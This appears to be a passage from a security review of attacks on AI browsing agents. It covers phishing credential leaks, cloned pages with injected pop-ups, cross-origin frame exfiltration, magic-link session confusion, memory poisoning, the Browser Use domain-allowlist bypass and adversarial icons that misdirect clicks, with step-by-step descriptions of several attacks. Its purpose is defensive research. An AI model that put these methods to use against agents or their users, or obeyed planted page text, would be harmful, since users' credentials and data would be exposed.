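The last part of *CredLeakBench* measures what the researchers call recovery, which means ignoring the phishing link and signing in at the real site without leaking anything. For example, a fake email might concern a bill that the user does have to pay. The agent could find the real address in either the account data or an earlier genuine email.

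Recovery was rare in the 672 cases where it was possible, with rates from 0% for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, which also leaked in 10.4% of those cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked, and it usually flagged the request instead of acting on it, which many users would find acceptable. GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when the account data held the full login address, but in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. Ahmed and colleagues count the few runs that included a correct login after a leak as leaks, since the attacker already has the data.

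### Copies that also give instructions

*CredLeakBench* keeps impersonation fairly separate from persuasion, but real phishing pages usually combine them. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which both are easy to identify. They cloned 80 real web pages and gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on the clones, such as searching for information or comparing options. The impersonation consists of the cloned page and a fake login page whose description matches it.

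The instruction appears in a pop-up over the clone. The pop-up presents logging in as a requirement for continuing, with a link to the fake login page below the text. One model wrote versions of the text for each page, and the researchers tested them on two other models, one of which had been warned about suspicious page instructions. If either test model didn't choose the login link, the system could revise the text and try again. The attacker didn't need to know the user's task.

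Agents using the Browser Use framework with four models clicked the fake login link in 93% of runs on average and entered private data in 86%. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average against agents using GPT-4o with three frameworks. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models may do better.

Searching a page doesn't normally require an account, so the agent left its plan and was also wrong about the site. This makes it a mixed attack in the terms used earlier. The experiment doesn't show how much the impersonation contributed, because the researchers didn't compare the clones with pages that didn't imitate a real site. They classify the whole attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits the pop-up better than the copied page.

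The social engineering tests by Wu and colleagues, which produced the 67.5% average success rate given earlier, provide some evidence about each part. Their "trusted entity" lures depend on impersonation, such as a message from the misspelt domain `bankofanerica.com`, and succeeded 75.8% of the time. Lures based on urgency and promises of a reward, which rely on persuasion and need no false identity, succeeded 62.6% and 69.8% of the time, respectively.

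Of the five patterns tested, the highest success rate (81.0%) came from the one closest to a pure confusion attack, in which only the page conflicts with what the agent knows. This is probably because the requested action itself gives the agent no reason to refuse.

When Wu and colleagues deleted words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted-entity pages, the average success rate fell by 14.3%, so most of those attacks still worked without them. In a course registration test, adding a sentence that asked the agent to proceed with the steps below to complete its registration raised success from 55.0% to 78.4%. The attack often worked without that sentence, apparently because the agents treated extra fields at the end of a form as part of the form.

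### Tying the password to the address

If the user has an account at `shop.example` and the agent follows a link to a copy of the site at `shop.example.pay-portal.test`, a password manager can prevent the agent's mistake from exposing the password.

1. When the user first saved the login, the manager stored the shop's address with the password.
2. The agent reaches the copy, takes it for the shop and asks to sign in.
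3. The manager gets the page's actual address from the browser and compares it with the stored one.
4. The addresses don't match, so the manager doesn't fill in the password.

The agent may still believe it is on the shop's site, but its belief doesn't affect the comparison. This only works if the password manager, not the agent, holds the password.

A passkey gives stronger protection because the user has no password to reveal. When someone creates a passkey, their device generates a key pair for the site's domain, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. To log in, the device signs a fresh challenge from the site together with the page's real origin, which the browser supplies. A copy of the shop on another domain can't obtain a signature from the shop's passkey to pass on to the real site.

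Products that do this for agents are recent. 1Password, a password manager, launched 1Password for Claude on July 16, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). When Claude needs to sign in, it sends a request describing what it is trying to do. 1Password treats that description as an untrusted claim and uses it only to look for matching logins. The user sees the requested login and can approve it, choose a different one or refuse. Anthropic explains that the user confirms with biometrics.

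1Password's browser extension then fills the login directly into the page, but only if the page matches a website saved with that login. A user who approves a request on a fake page therefore doesn't give away the password. Claude stops reading the page until the extension has filled and submitted the form. If submission fails, the extension clears the password before Claude starts reading again.

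Google Password Manager can similarly sign Gemini, the agent in Google's Chrome browser, in to a site without giving it the password, if the user permits this, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. 9to5Google reports that Chrome asks the user before such a sign-in.

By default, 1Password matches logins by main domain, so it can offer a login saved for `auth.example.com` on `support.example.com`. This is convenient for sites that use several subdomains, but it protects less than an exact origin match because the login could also match on a subdomain that an attacker has taken over.

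The agent must also be unable to operate the password manager. The Hacker News reports that Zenity's researchers used an injected instruction to make Comet take over a user's 1Password account when the extension was installed and unlocked. Perplexity has since addressed the problem. 1Password now removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab that a compatible agent controls, so the agent can't click through them to reach other logins.

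### Asking the model to check

A simpler approach is to tell the model to check the address before it enters a password. *CredLeakBench* tested this by giving agents the official domain and an instruction to compare it with the page's domain. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and Opus 4.8's from 46.9% to 12.0%. Five of the seven models also completed more genuine logins, probably because they could recognise the right site. General advice to act safely, without the official domain, had very little effect.

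In another condition, a tool made the comparison for the agent, and the five closed-source models had leak rates between 12.5% and 20.3%. Both Claude models had a rate of exactly 12.5%, which is also the share of phishing pages that had the right host but no encryption. They may well have caught every wrong host and missed only the lack of encryption.

That is a large improvement, but the agent still held the password and could decide what to do with the tool's result. Six of the benchmark's eight faults put the form on the wrong host. If a password manager had held the passwords instead of the agent, it would not have filled in any of those forms, however persuasive the page. A strict origin match would also reject plain `http`, because the scheme is part of the origin, while a match on the domain alone might allow it.

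A second model can act as the checker, such as Wu and colleagues' Supervisor, which compares the page with facts the agent already has before the agent takes a risky step. For example, it can detect that a form would send a reply to `hrs@company.com` instead of the `hr@company.com` given in the task. Supervisor reduced successful attacks by 78.1% on average. Its mistakes included missing contradictions on pages with a lot of text.

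An attacker can also use a model's judgments to improve a fake page. In March 2026, The Hacker News reported a follow-up by Guardio, which had intercepted messages between Comet and the AI service behind it that showed what the agent flagged as suspicious about a phishing page. Guardio fed these messages to a system that rewrote the page repeatedly until Comet accepted it, which took less than four minutes. The finished page should then work on other people using the same agent. Rewriting the page doesn't defeat address matching, because the copy's address still differs from the stored one.

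### When there is no stored address to match

An address match can't protect a password that the agent already knows. The agents in *LoginTrap* had the user's private data in their task background, and those in *CredLeakBench* could read it from the account data. A user can also give the agent a password by pasting it into the chat, and an agent with access to email may find one in an old message. The agent can then type the password into any form. An agent can also ask the user for a password, as Comet did on the fake Wells Fargo page. 1Password can warn someone who pastes a password into a site that isn't saved with that password, but the user can ignore the warning.

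A password manager also can't catch a fake site if the user has no account with the real shop, because it has no saved address to compare. If the agent creates an account on a copy of the shop's site, it may save the new login under the copy's address, and the manager will then fill it in there every time. The agent needs to get the correct address from somewhere other than the page, such as the user's request or an earlier receipt. A plan made in advance could also restrict which sites the agent may visit.

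Card details are harder to protect because people use the same card at many shops. 1Password acknowledges that information not tied to a domain is more vulnerable, and it always asks for confirmation before filling in a card. Many payment forms put the card number in one frame and the security code in another, and requiring an exact origin match would break those forms, so 1Password fills card details across frames from different origins.

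In Guardio's test, the card details came from the browser's saved data, so protecting the user's Walmart password would not have stopped the purchase. At launch, 1Password for Claude covered only logins and one-time codes. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that 1Password planned to add payment cards and identity details.

Some dishonest shops don't imitate another site. A site called `bargain-kettles.test` might take £40 and send nothing. Its address is genuine, and a password or passkey created there will work on every later visit. Checking the address can't protect an agent that identifies the site correctly but wrongly trusts the seller to deliver. Guardio recommends that agents consult lists of known bad sites, but new sites take time to be added. The Wells Fargo phishing page in its test had been online for several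 days, and Google Safe Browsing still hadn't flagged it.

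## Mixing up origins within one page or session

An agent can be on the genuine site and still be wrong about whose content it is reading or whose account it is using. The page can include a frame from another company or text from an advertiser's script, and the browser may be logged in to an attacker's account. Checking the address exposes a fake shop, but it doesn't reveal these problems because the address is correct.

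### Frames read as part of the page

On the shop page in the first section, the advertisement and the card form were each in a frame from a different origin, but the agent's listing mixed both with the shop's own content.

Mixing up origins can leak data even when nobody is attacking. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, published in June 2026, tested this with BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. The researchers placed a synthetic page of private information, such as an inbox or an insurance account, in a frame on an imitation of a public site such as X or GitHub. The user then asked the agent to summarise the page and write the summary in a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame into the outer page in every run, with all three models tested.

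The leak was hard to avoid in this setup because the user asked about the whole page, which included the frame. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no frame and no planted text. Private pages also rarely appear in frames on other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that many sites refuse to load inside another site's page, and that browsers often withhold the cookies needed to show the user's account there. Much more often, the private page is on the outside and the frame holds an advertisement.

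In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested which of seven agentic browsers had agents that could read across these boundaries. They put a different fact about a person called Alice in each test page, such as that she liked cats in the outer page and that she liked horses in the frame. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which let it click and type.

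| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
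| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

One success was enough for a "yes", and a "no" required at least three more failed attempts in fresh chats. The table therefore shows what each agent did at least once, not how often. A "no" could mean that the harness withheld the content or that the model declined to use it. Firefox was the clearest case of the harness withholding content, because it sent the model only the outer page's text, in a prompt the user could see.

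None of the agents distinguished between frames by origin. Each agent either read frames from both the same site and other sites, or read neither. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome reported only the visible part of a frame from another origin, probably because they saw it in a screenshot. A harness that removed such frames from the text listing would therefore need to blank them out in the screenshot too. These two agents also read a test password from a field that showed it as dots.

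### The attack on Atlas

To steal data through a frame, an attacker needs an agent that can read the frame and then send its contents somewhere. In Agent Mode, Atlas could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on it had four steps:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which loads a page from another origin in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen.
3. Planted text tells the agent to include the frame in its summary and type the summary into a form on the attacker's page.
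4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the frame's contents.

The attack also worked in reverse, with text planted in a frame taking content from the surrounding page. This version is more worrying because an attacker can buy an advertisement to place the frame on a page where the user is logged in, and it doesn't require a private site to let other sites frame it.

Both versions start with an indirect prompt injection, since the user asked only for a summary and the instruction to fill in a form came from the planted text. The injection can expose content from other origins because the harness doesn't keep them separate. If the harness had shown the model only the attacker's document, an agent that obeyed the planted text would have sent the attacker a summary of the attacker's own page.

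Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions, as the table shows. Their models refused a basic injection attempt, but the researchers weren't trying to write a sophisticated one, so the results don't show that these three were safe.

OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection is fair about the planted text, which the researchers call simplified, but it doesn't address the mixing up of origins. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, so the result matters mainly as evidence about the design.

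An agent that can act across origins also lets one site act on another. Claude in Chrome was the most powerful of the seven agents in this respect, because it ran as an extension and could execute its own code in any page or frame. In one test, a frame contained a request to change the page around it, and Claude made the change after the user confirmed. The same-origin policy would have stopped the frame's own code from making that change.

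### Text that scripts write into the page

A frame has its own origin, which a harness can look up. But if the shop loads an advertiser's script directly into its page, anything the script writes there gets the shop's origin.

Iqbal loaded 1,270 real pages with their live third-party content and found that browsers credit 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element using a tool from INTACT, a system that limits what an agent can do with each element.

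The figure includes elements that a third party's script only modified, so one of the shop's own buttons could count if an outside script had adjusted it. Many third-party elements, such as booking forms, are also useful. The figure therefore doesn't show that most third-party elements are disguised advertisements. But a harness that labelled every line of the shop's listing with its browser origin would still label much outside content as the shop's.

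The shop's owner may not know who supplied all of it either. Iqbal cites research that found a median of 66 third parties per site among the thousand most popular sites. About half of websites display content from third parties they didn't load themselves, because one third party's script can load another's.

An attacker doesn't need to control any of these scripts. An honest company might provide a "recommended products" box whose script fetches short promotional notes from sellers and writes them into the shop's page. A dishonest seller could submit a note that reads like a message from the shop, such as "This model has been replaced by the one below". An agent that bought the replacement would have fallen for a confusion attack. It would still be shopping for the user, but it would wrongly believe that the shop had recommended the change. The browser's record would support that belief,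 because it would list the shop as the element's origin.

### The right site, the wrong account

Session confusion makes an agent act on a genuine site in an account the attacker chose. Trail of Bits demonstrated it in January 2026 using a magic link, a login link that a site emails to a user instead of asking for a password. Opening the link logs anyone in to the account it was made for.

The attacker requests a magic link for their own account, but doesn't open it. They put it on a web page along with planted instructions. When the user asks the agent to summarise the page, the agent opens the link, and the site logs the user's browser in to the attacker's account. The user may not notice, because they only asked for a summary.

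Suppose the site is a shop, and the user later asks the agent to save a new card and delivery address. The agent opens the correct site and enters the correct details in the correct form, but saves them where the attacker can see them. Trail of Bits demonstrated the silent login and described the later leak as a possibility. The firm didn't name the affected products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

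Its threat model explains where the attack fits. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, chiefly those of the company that runs the model
- browsing origins, meaning each site that holds some of the user's private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and files

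Each of the model's four violation classes is an unwanted movement of data between zones.

| Class | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads a malicious page |
| CTX_IN | From browsing origins into the chat context, and often on to the model's servers | The agent reads the user's private messages |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to an account |
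| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

Attackers combine these movements. Session confusion uses INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN. Theft from a logged-in account uses INJECTION to give the order, CTX_IN to fetch the data and CTX_OUT to send it out. The attack on Atlas follows the same pattern. INJECTION on its own can spread false information. Trail of Bits used a document to get an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

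INJECTION is broader here than indirect prompt injection. It covers any untrusted data that enters the chat, including a false statement that contains no instruction. The model is useful for finding where a barrier would help, but it doesn't record whether the agent did something outside the user's request.

The session confusion attack in the demonstration has two stages. The first, opening the magic link, is an injection because logging in is not part of summarising a page. The second, saving the card, is what the user asked for, and goes wrong only because the agent mistakes the attacker's account for the user's. The attack might also work without an injection. If a user asked an agent to follow up on an email about an order, and the email's "View your order" button were a magic link for the attacker's account, following it would be an ordinary step in the task. Trail of Bits didn't test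 this version.

Protections against fake sites don't help much here. The address is genuine, so a password manager has no mismatch to detect, and the magic link works without the user's password or passkey. The agent or harness could catch the mistake by comparing the account name with the user's before saving anything. A site can also refuse a magic link unless it is opened in the browser that requested it.

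Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that can't read or set the user's cookies. The magic link would then log in only the isolated browser, leaving the user's own session unchanged. The agent also couldn't use the user's logged-in accounts unless the user logged in again inside the isolated browser.

### Information that loses its source

Agents can also mix up origins over time. An agent keeps a history of what it has read, and some products carry parts of that history into later chats. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet for everything that Alice liked, and it correctly listed seven animals from pages on two domains. Atlas was less reliable when the researchers asked it to remember the contents of named tabs, and it sometimes answered with information from other pages.

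The researchers describe how an attacker might exploit this. A user visits a phishing page that gives a false phone number for their bank. The agent may recognise the page as phishing at the time, but the number can stay in its history, and the agent may supply it when the user later asks for the bank's number. The researchers call this memory poisoning. It needs no planted instruction, so it would be a confusion attack, and it would take effect long after the agent has left the page. They didn't demonstrate the full attack, but in Atlas, Gemini and Comet they saw the mixing of memories that it relies on.

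A history that spans several sites also gives an attacker more to steal through an injection. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measured this with a benchmark, SOPBench. In each run, the user gave the agent two harmless tasks. The first involved private information on one of ten kinds of site, including banks, airlines and pharmacies. The second took place on an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the attacker had planted text asking for the information from the first site. The agent no longer had the first site open, but its history still contained what it had read there.

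The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so a partial leak didn't count. They ran each of the 50 site combinations 100 times on open-source agents, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand. The published results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5, and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

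Atlas gave up the data far more often on Google Forms (29 of 30 runs) than on GitHub (12 of 30). Forms normally collect personal details, so a request for them may seem less out of place there, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The attacker also controlled the whole form, but only a post or comment on GitHub.

The researchers also made the attack more effective by having one model repeatedly revise the planted text and another score each attempt. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on the imitation Reddit pages, this raised the average violation rate from about 20% to about 54%.

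### Rules for agents that visit several origins

A browser can't simply confine an agent to one origin, because many tasks involve more than one. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of collecting ingredients from a recipe site and adding them to a cart on a shopping site. The browser has to let the agent take the ingredients to the shopping site while keeping the user's email away from the recipe site.

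Trail of Bits proposes the simplest rule. The harness keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent can make requests freely. If it contains one origin, the agent can contact only that origin, and if it contains more than one, the agent can't make any requests. The rule makes it very hard for one site to take data from another through the agent, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It also rules out the recipe task, because the agent couldn't make any requests after loading both sites.

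Parker's post, which Google published in December 2025, describes a more flexible design called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function decides which of the origins proposed by the planning model are relevant, and sorts them into two sets:

- From read-only origins, the agent can take in content.
- On read-writable origins, it can also click and type.

For the recipe task, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. Chrome would not show the model a frame from any other origin, such as an advertisement. Before the agent moved to a new origin or followed a redirect to one, a separate check would decide whether that origin suited the task. Neither the gating function nor this check receives the untrusted page content, so a page's text can't influence them to add its origin to either set. Another check limits model-generated addresses to known public ones, because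 a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing several weeks after the post, found that Gemini in Chrome could still read frames from other origins. They also point out that Google doesn't explain how it determines relevance, or how well that decision holds up against an attacker.

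The full design can hide an advertisement that has its own frame, but as Iqbal points out, text that the advertiser's script writes into the shop's page has the shop's origin. Chrome would let that text through with the rest of the page. Removing the shop from the set would stop the agent from doing its task.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* proposes tracking the data instead of the pages. Its system, SOPGuard, works as follows:

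1. When the agent reads something, SOPGuard labels it with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from it, such as a summary or an average, the new item inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

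The second step is harder. Labeling each new item with every site in the history would be safe but would trigger constant false alarms, so SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier items it used. The researchers compared its answers with labels assigned by people, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, so the method may not suit weaker models.

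SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero, both with and without an attacker, and made tasks take 2% to 6% longer. The rate is zero partly because the researchers treat any transfer the user approves as authorised. A user who approves a transfer without reading the warning could still lose data.

An attacker could also try to corrupt the labels by planting text that makes the model attribute the stolen data to the current page. Handwritten attacks of this kind barely raised the violation rate, and optimised ones raised it slightly but needed many more tries. Stronger attacks may be possible, since the labels depend partly on a model that reads the attacker's text.

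Looking for the planted text worked less well. The researchers tested five detectors on the pages where the leaks happened, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the malicious pages of any type, but flagged 44% of the clean Google Forms pages. Such detectors also have nothing to find in the leak through a frame, which involves no planted text.

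SOPGuard and Chrome's origin sets share a weakness because both identify content by the origin the browser assigns it. SOPGuard would label the dishonest seller's note as coming from the shop. Its check applies when the agent types, so it also wouldn't stop a click on the wrong "Buy now" link.

Session confusion also gets past both defenses. The attacker's account is on the shop's own origin, which would be in Chrome's read-writable set. If the card number came from the user's request, it would carry no label from another site for SOPGuard to flag. If it came from another site, the user would see a warning that named the genuine shop, and would probably approve.

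### Finding the host in an address

All of these rules depend on working out an address's origin correctly, and addresses have a feature that makes this easy to get wrong. The part between `//` and the next slash can contain login details as well as a host. If it contains an `@`, whatever comes before the `@` is a username, optionally followed by a colon and a password. In this address, the host is therefore `other.example`:

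```
https://bank.example@other.example
```

The browser contacts `other.example`, and `bank.example` is only a username. As with the lookalike addresses in the previous section, reading from the right identifies the actual host.

The Browser Use framework had a bug involving this feature, CVE-2025-47241. The framework's `allowed_domains` setting lets a developer list the sites that an agent may visit. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik's company, ARIMLABS, found a way around this restriction by reading the source code, and they report it in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025).

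OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the faulty code. Suppose the list contains only `bank.example`, and the agent tries to open `https://bank.example:x@other.example`:

1. The code takes the part after `//`, which is `bank.example:x@other.example`.
2. It tries to remove a port number by discarding everything from the first colon onwards.
3. This leaves `bank.example`, which is on the list, so the code allows the visit.
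4. The browser parses the address correctly and opens `other.example`.

The colon is essential because without it, the code would have compared all of `bank.example@other.example` with the list, found no match and blocked the visit.

Version 0.1.45 of Browser Use fixed the flaw in May 2025. The developer pirate (2025) changed the check to use only the actual hostname and added tests for such addresses. Addresses that include login details for a permitted site still work.

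Estimates of the bug's severity differ widely. OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 4.0 (medium). The bug does harm only if something leads the agent to open a specially written address. An attacker who managed this could send the agent to any site, or to services on the developer's own machine and internal network. The bug made no difference to developers who hadn't set a list of allowed sites, since Browser Use let their agents visit any site anyway. But developers who did set one probably wanted it to restrict the agent even when the model had been misled.

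Moving the decision from the model into code therefore helps only if the code identifies the same destination for an address as the browser does. A harness can get the origin of an open page from the browser, but that is too late to stop some attacks, because opening an address can itself send data. So the harness has to check the address before opening it, and parse it the same way the browser does.

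## Steering the agent to the wrong element

An agent can be on the right site, in the right account, and still press the wrong button. On the shop page from the first section, it has to click the "Buy now" that belongs to the trail shoes and leave the advertisement's "Buy now" alone. An agent that works from a screenshot gets there in five steps:

1. The model describes its target in words, such as "the Buy now button under the price".
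2. A grounding model, which may be the same model, looks for something in the screenshot that fits the description.
3. It writes out a position, usually as ordinary digits, one at a time.
4. The harness reads the digits as numbers and scales them to the size of the screen.
5. The browser sends the click to whatever lies on top at that point.

An attacker can add a fake button that fits the description as well as the genuine one, slightly alter pixels to change the click coordinates the agent produces, or place an invisible layer over a button to intercept the click.

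The first digit of a coordinate matters most. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1,000 across the screen, with the shop's button at 310 and the advertisement's at 710. Changing the first digit from 3 to 7 sends the click to the advertisement. An error in the last digit moves the click by less than a hundredth of the screen's width, so it probably still hits the right button.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, March 2026) defined this failure. A visual confused deputy event occurs when the model uses a screenshot to choose coordinates for one element, but those coordinates belong to a different element on the real screen. The definition doesn't require an attacker. The paper lists three causes: ordinary grounding errors, screenshots altered by a compromised agent, and pages that change after the agent takes the screenshot (covered in the next section).

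The definition clearly fits an agent that aims at the shop's button but clicks the advertisement's instead. It fits less well when the agent mistakes the advertisement's button for the shop's and clicks exactly where it intended. Both mistakes lead to the same click, but a check that catches one can easily miss the other.

### How often agents misclick on their own

Liu and colleagues argue that agents misclick so often that an attack would be indistinguishable from an ordinary error. Their main evidence is that 56.7% of agents' actions miss the intended target, a figure they attribute to *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, October 2025). That benchmark extends OSWorld by letting agents call software tools as well as click.

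The main results in the earlier version of *OSWorld-MCP* give the share of tasks that each agent completed, not the rate of missed clicks. The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps, so the other 56.7% appears to be the share of tasks that failed. An agent can fail a task without misclicking, by misunderstanding it or running out of steps. If 56.7% of clicks missed, the chance of ten accurate clicks in a row would be about 1 in 4,300. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper gives a completion rate of 45.0% for the same model and step limit.

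The other figure they rely on does measure grounding. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, first posted in January 2025) asked models to locate 1,581 targets in screenshots of software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. The best model, OS-Atlas-7B, found 18.9% of them. Adding GPT-4o to suggest where to look raised this to 48.1%. By October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* reported 52.8% with a model of similar size to OS-Atlas.

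These targets are also far smaller than most buttons on a web page. They fill 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in an older test of everyday screens. OS-Atlas does much better on everyday screens. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) tested it on 1,272 desktop, web and phone tasks before attacking it, and it got 1,071 (84%) right.

Accidental misclicks are a real problem, but on ordinary web pages the rate is probably much lower than 56.7%. An attack that makes an agent misclick repeatedly would therefore be easier to notice than Liu and colleagues suggest. They also predict that grounding errors will persist for the foreseeable future, but their evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

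### Decoy buttons and pop-ups

An attacker who can only supply content, such as a paid advertisement, can still draw a fake button in it. In *Magnetic Ads*, a 2025 student paper, Navot tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model. When asked where to click to get a deal, each model chose a place inside the fake advertisement in all three tries. Finding a design that worked required fewer than five queries per model and no access to the model's internals.

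The advertisement only has to look like what the agent is looking for, so this is a confusion attack with no injected task. Three tries per model are too few to give a success rate, and the test used a question about getting a deal, which suits an advertisement unusually well. Each model also saw a different advertisement, so the test doesn't show whether one design would work on all three.

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested pop-ups more thoroughly, but on five older models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It added pop-ups to 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. When a pop-up was present, the agents clicked it in 86% of steps on average. The harness ignored those clicks, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm they would have caused.

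The standard pop-up had a headline that summarised the user's task, an instruction to click at the pop-up's exact position, and the word "OK" to make it look like a button. For agents that also read the accessibility tree, it included a text description that repeated the headline and the instruction. To write this, an attacker would have to know the user's request and the pop-up's position, which an advertiser normally wouldn't know.

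Zhang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. In the table, a "tagged" agent receives the accessibility tree and a screenshot with a number on each clickable element. Each percentage is the share of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up.

| Pop-up | Screenshot only, OSWorld | Tagged, OSWorld | Tagged, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Headline guesses the user's task from the screen | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
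| Headline is a virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction says only to click "here" | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| "ADVERTISEMENT" replaces "OK" | 66.5 | 77.9 | 56.7 |
| No text description | n/a | 68.1 | 42.9 |

Much of the effect came from the information in the text. When the instruction no longer gave the pop-up's position, the screenshot agent's click rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3%, although the pop-up looked almost the same. The standard instruction included the coordinates, so the model could copy them without having to find the pop-up. The rate fell much less for a tagged agent, which could still select the pop-up by its number.

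The screenshot agent's inaccurate clicking had therefore been protecting it from pop-ups. A newer model with better grounding would lose that protection, though it may also have learned not to click pop-ups.

A blank pop-up only slightly lowered the share of tasks that the agents completed, so appearance alone had little effect. Unlike the fake cookie notices described earlier, the full version is a mixed attack, because it gives an order and also falsely implies that the pop-up is part of the user's task. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups barely helped, perhaps because the models couldn't reliably distinguish a pop-up from the rest of the screen.

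### Icons that draw the click

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, removed the orders altogether. Their attack, published in April 2026, adds harmless-looking icons to a screenshot and leaves the correct target in view. The icons come from real websites, phone apps and desktop programs. The attack works as follows:

1. An editing model receives the screenshot, the instruction and the correct target, and proposes up to three icons and where to put them.
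2. A program finds the closest match for each in a large library of icons. It rejects any that would cover too much of the target or look too much like it.
3. The model under attack says where it would click.
4. If it still picks the target, the program keeps the most promising version and adds more icons to it. There are up to five rounds, with three proposals in each.

The researchers started with 885 screenshots that two specialised models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, had already handled correctly. They tuned one set of icons against each model and tested both sets on other models. For five of the 19 models tested, the table lists the percentage of screenshots on which the model missed the target at least once in up to 15 tries. It excludes screenshots the model got wrong before the attack. The figures for random icons are approximate.

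| Model under attack | Random icons | Icons tuned on UI-TARS | Icons tuned on GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 22.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 86.9 | 88.9 |

The two sets of icons worked about equally well against any given model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose internals the researchers couldn't inspect. They call this match between the sets near-perfect transfer. Vulnerability still varied between models, with success rates from 22% to 89%. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is unreliable because the model handled only about 11% of the screenshots correctly to begin with.

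Clutter alone can make a model miss its target, so Yang and colleagues also counted the clicks that landed on a planted icon. An attacker who wants the agent to press something in particular needs this kind of click. With icons tuned on UI-TARS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked one on 15.3% of the screenshots and UI-TARS on 23.7%. Random icons attracted almost no clicks, even when the model missed its target.

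The test behind the 22% rate for Claude favors the attacker, who gets up to 15 tries at the same screenshot. After three tries, the rate was 7%. The editing model was also given the instruction and the correct target, and it could put icons anywhere on the screen. An advertiser can't do that, although someone who controls part of a page's layout might come closer.

Placement mattered less than the choice of icon. When the researchers kept the editing model's descriptions but placed the icons at random, UI-TARS still missed on 27.4% of screenshots, compared with 33.0% for the full attack. An attacker with little control over placement might therefore keep much of the effect, though a fixed advertising slot is more restrictive than a random position.

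### Changing pixels with access to the model

Anyone who looks can see a planted icon, but an attacker with a copy of the model can alter an image in ways people would hardly notice. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to move the answer toward the one they want. They repeat this until the model gives that answer.

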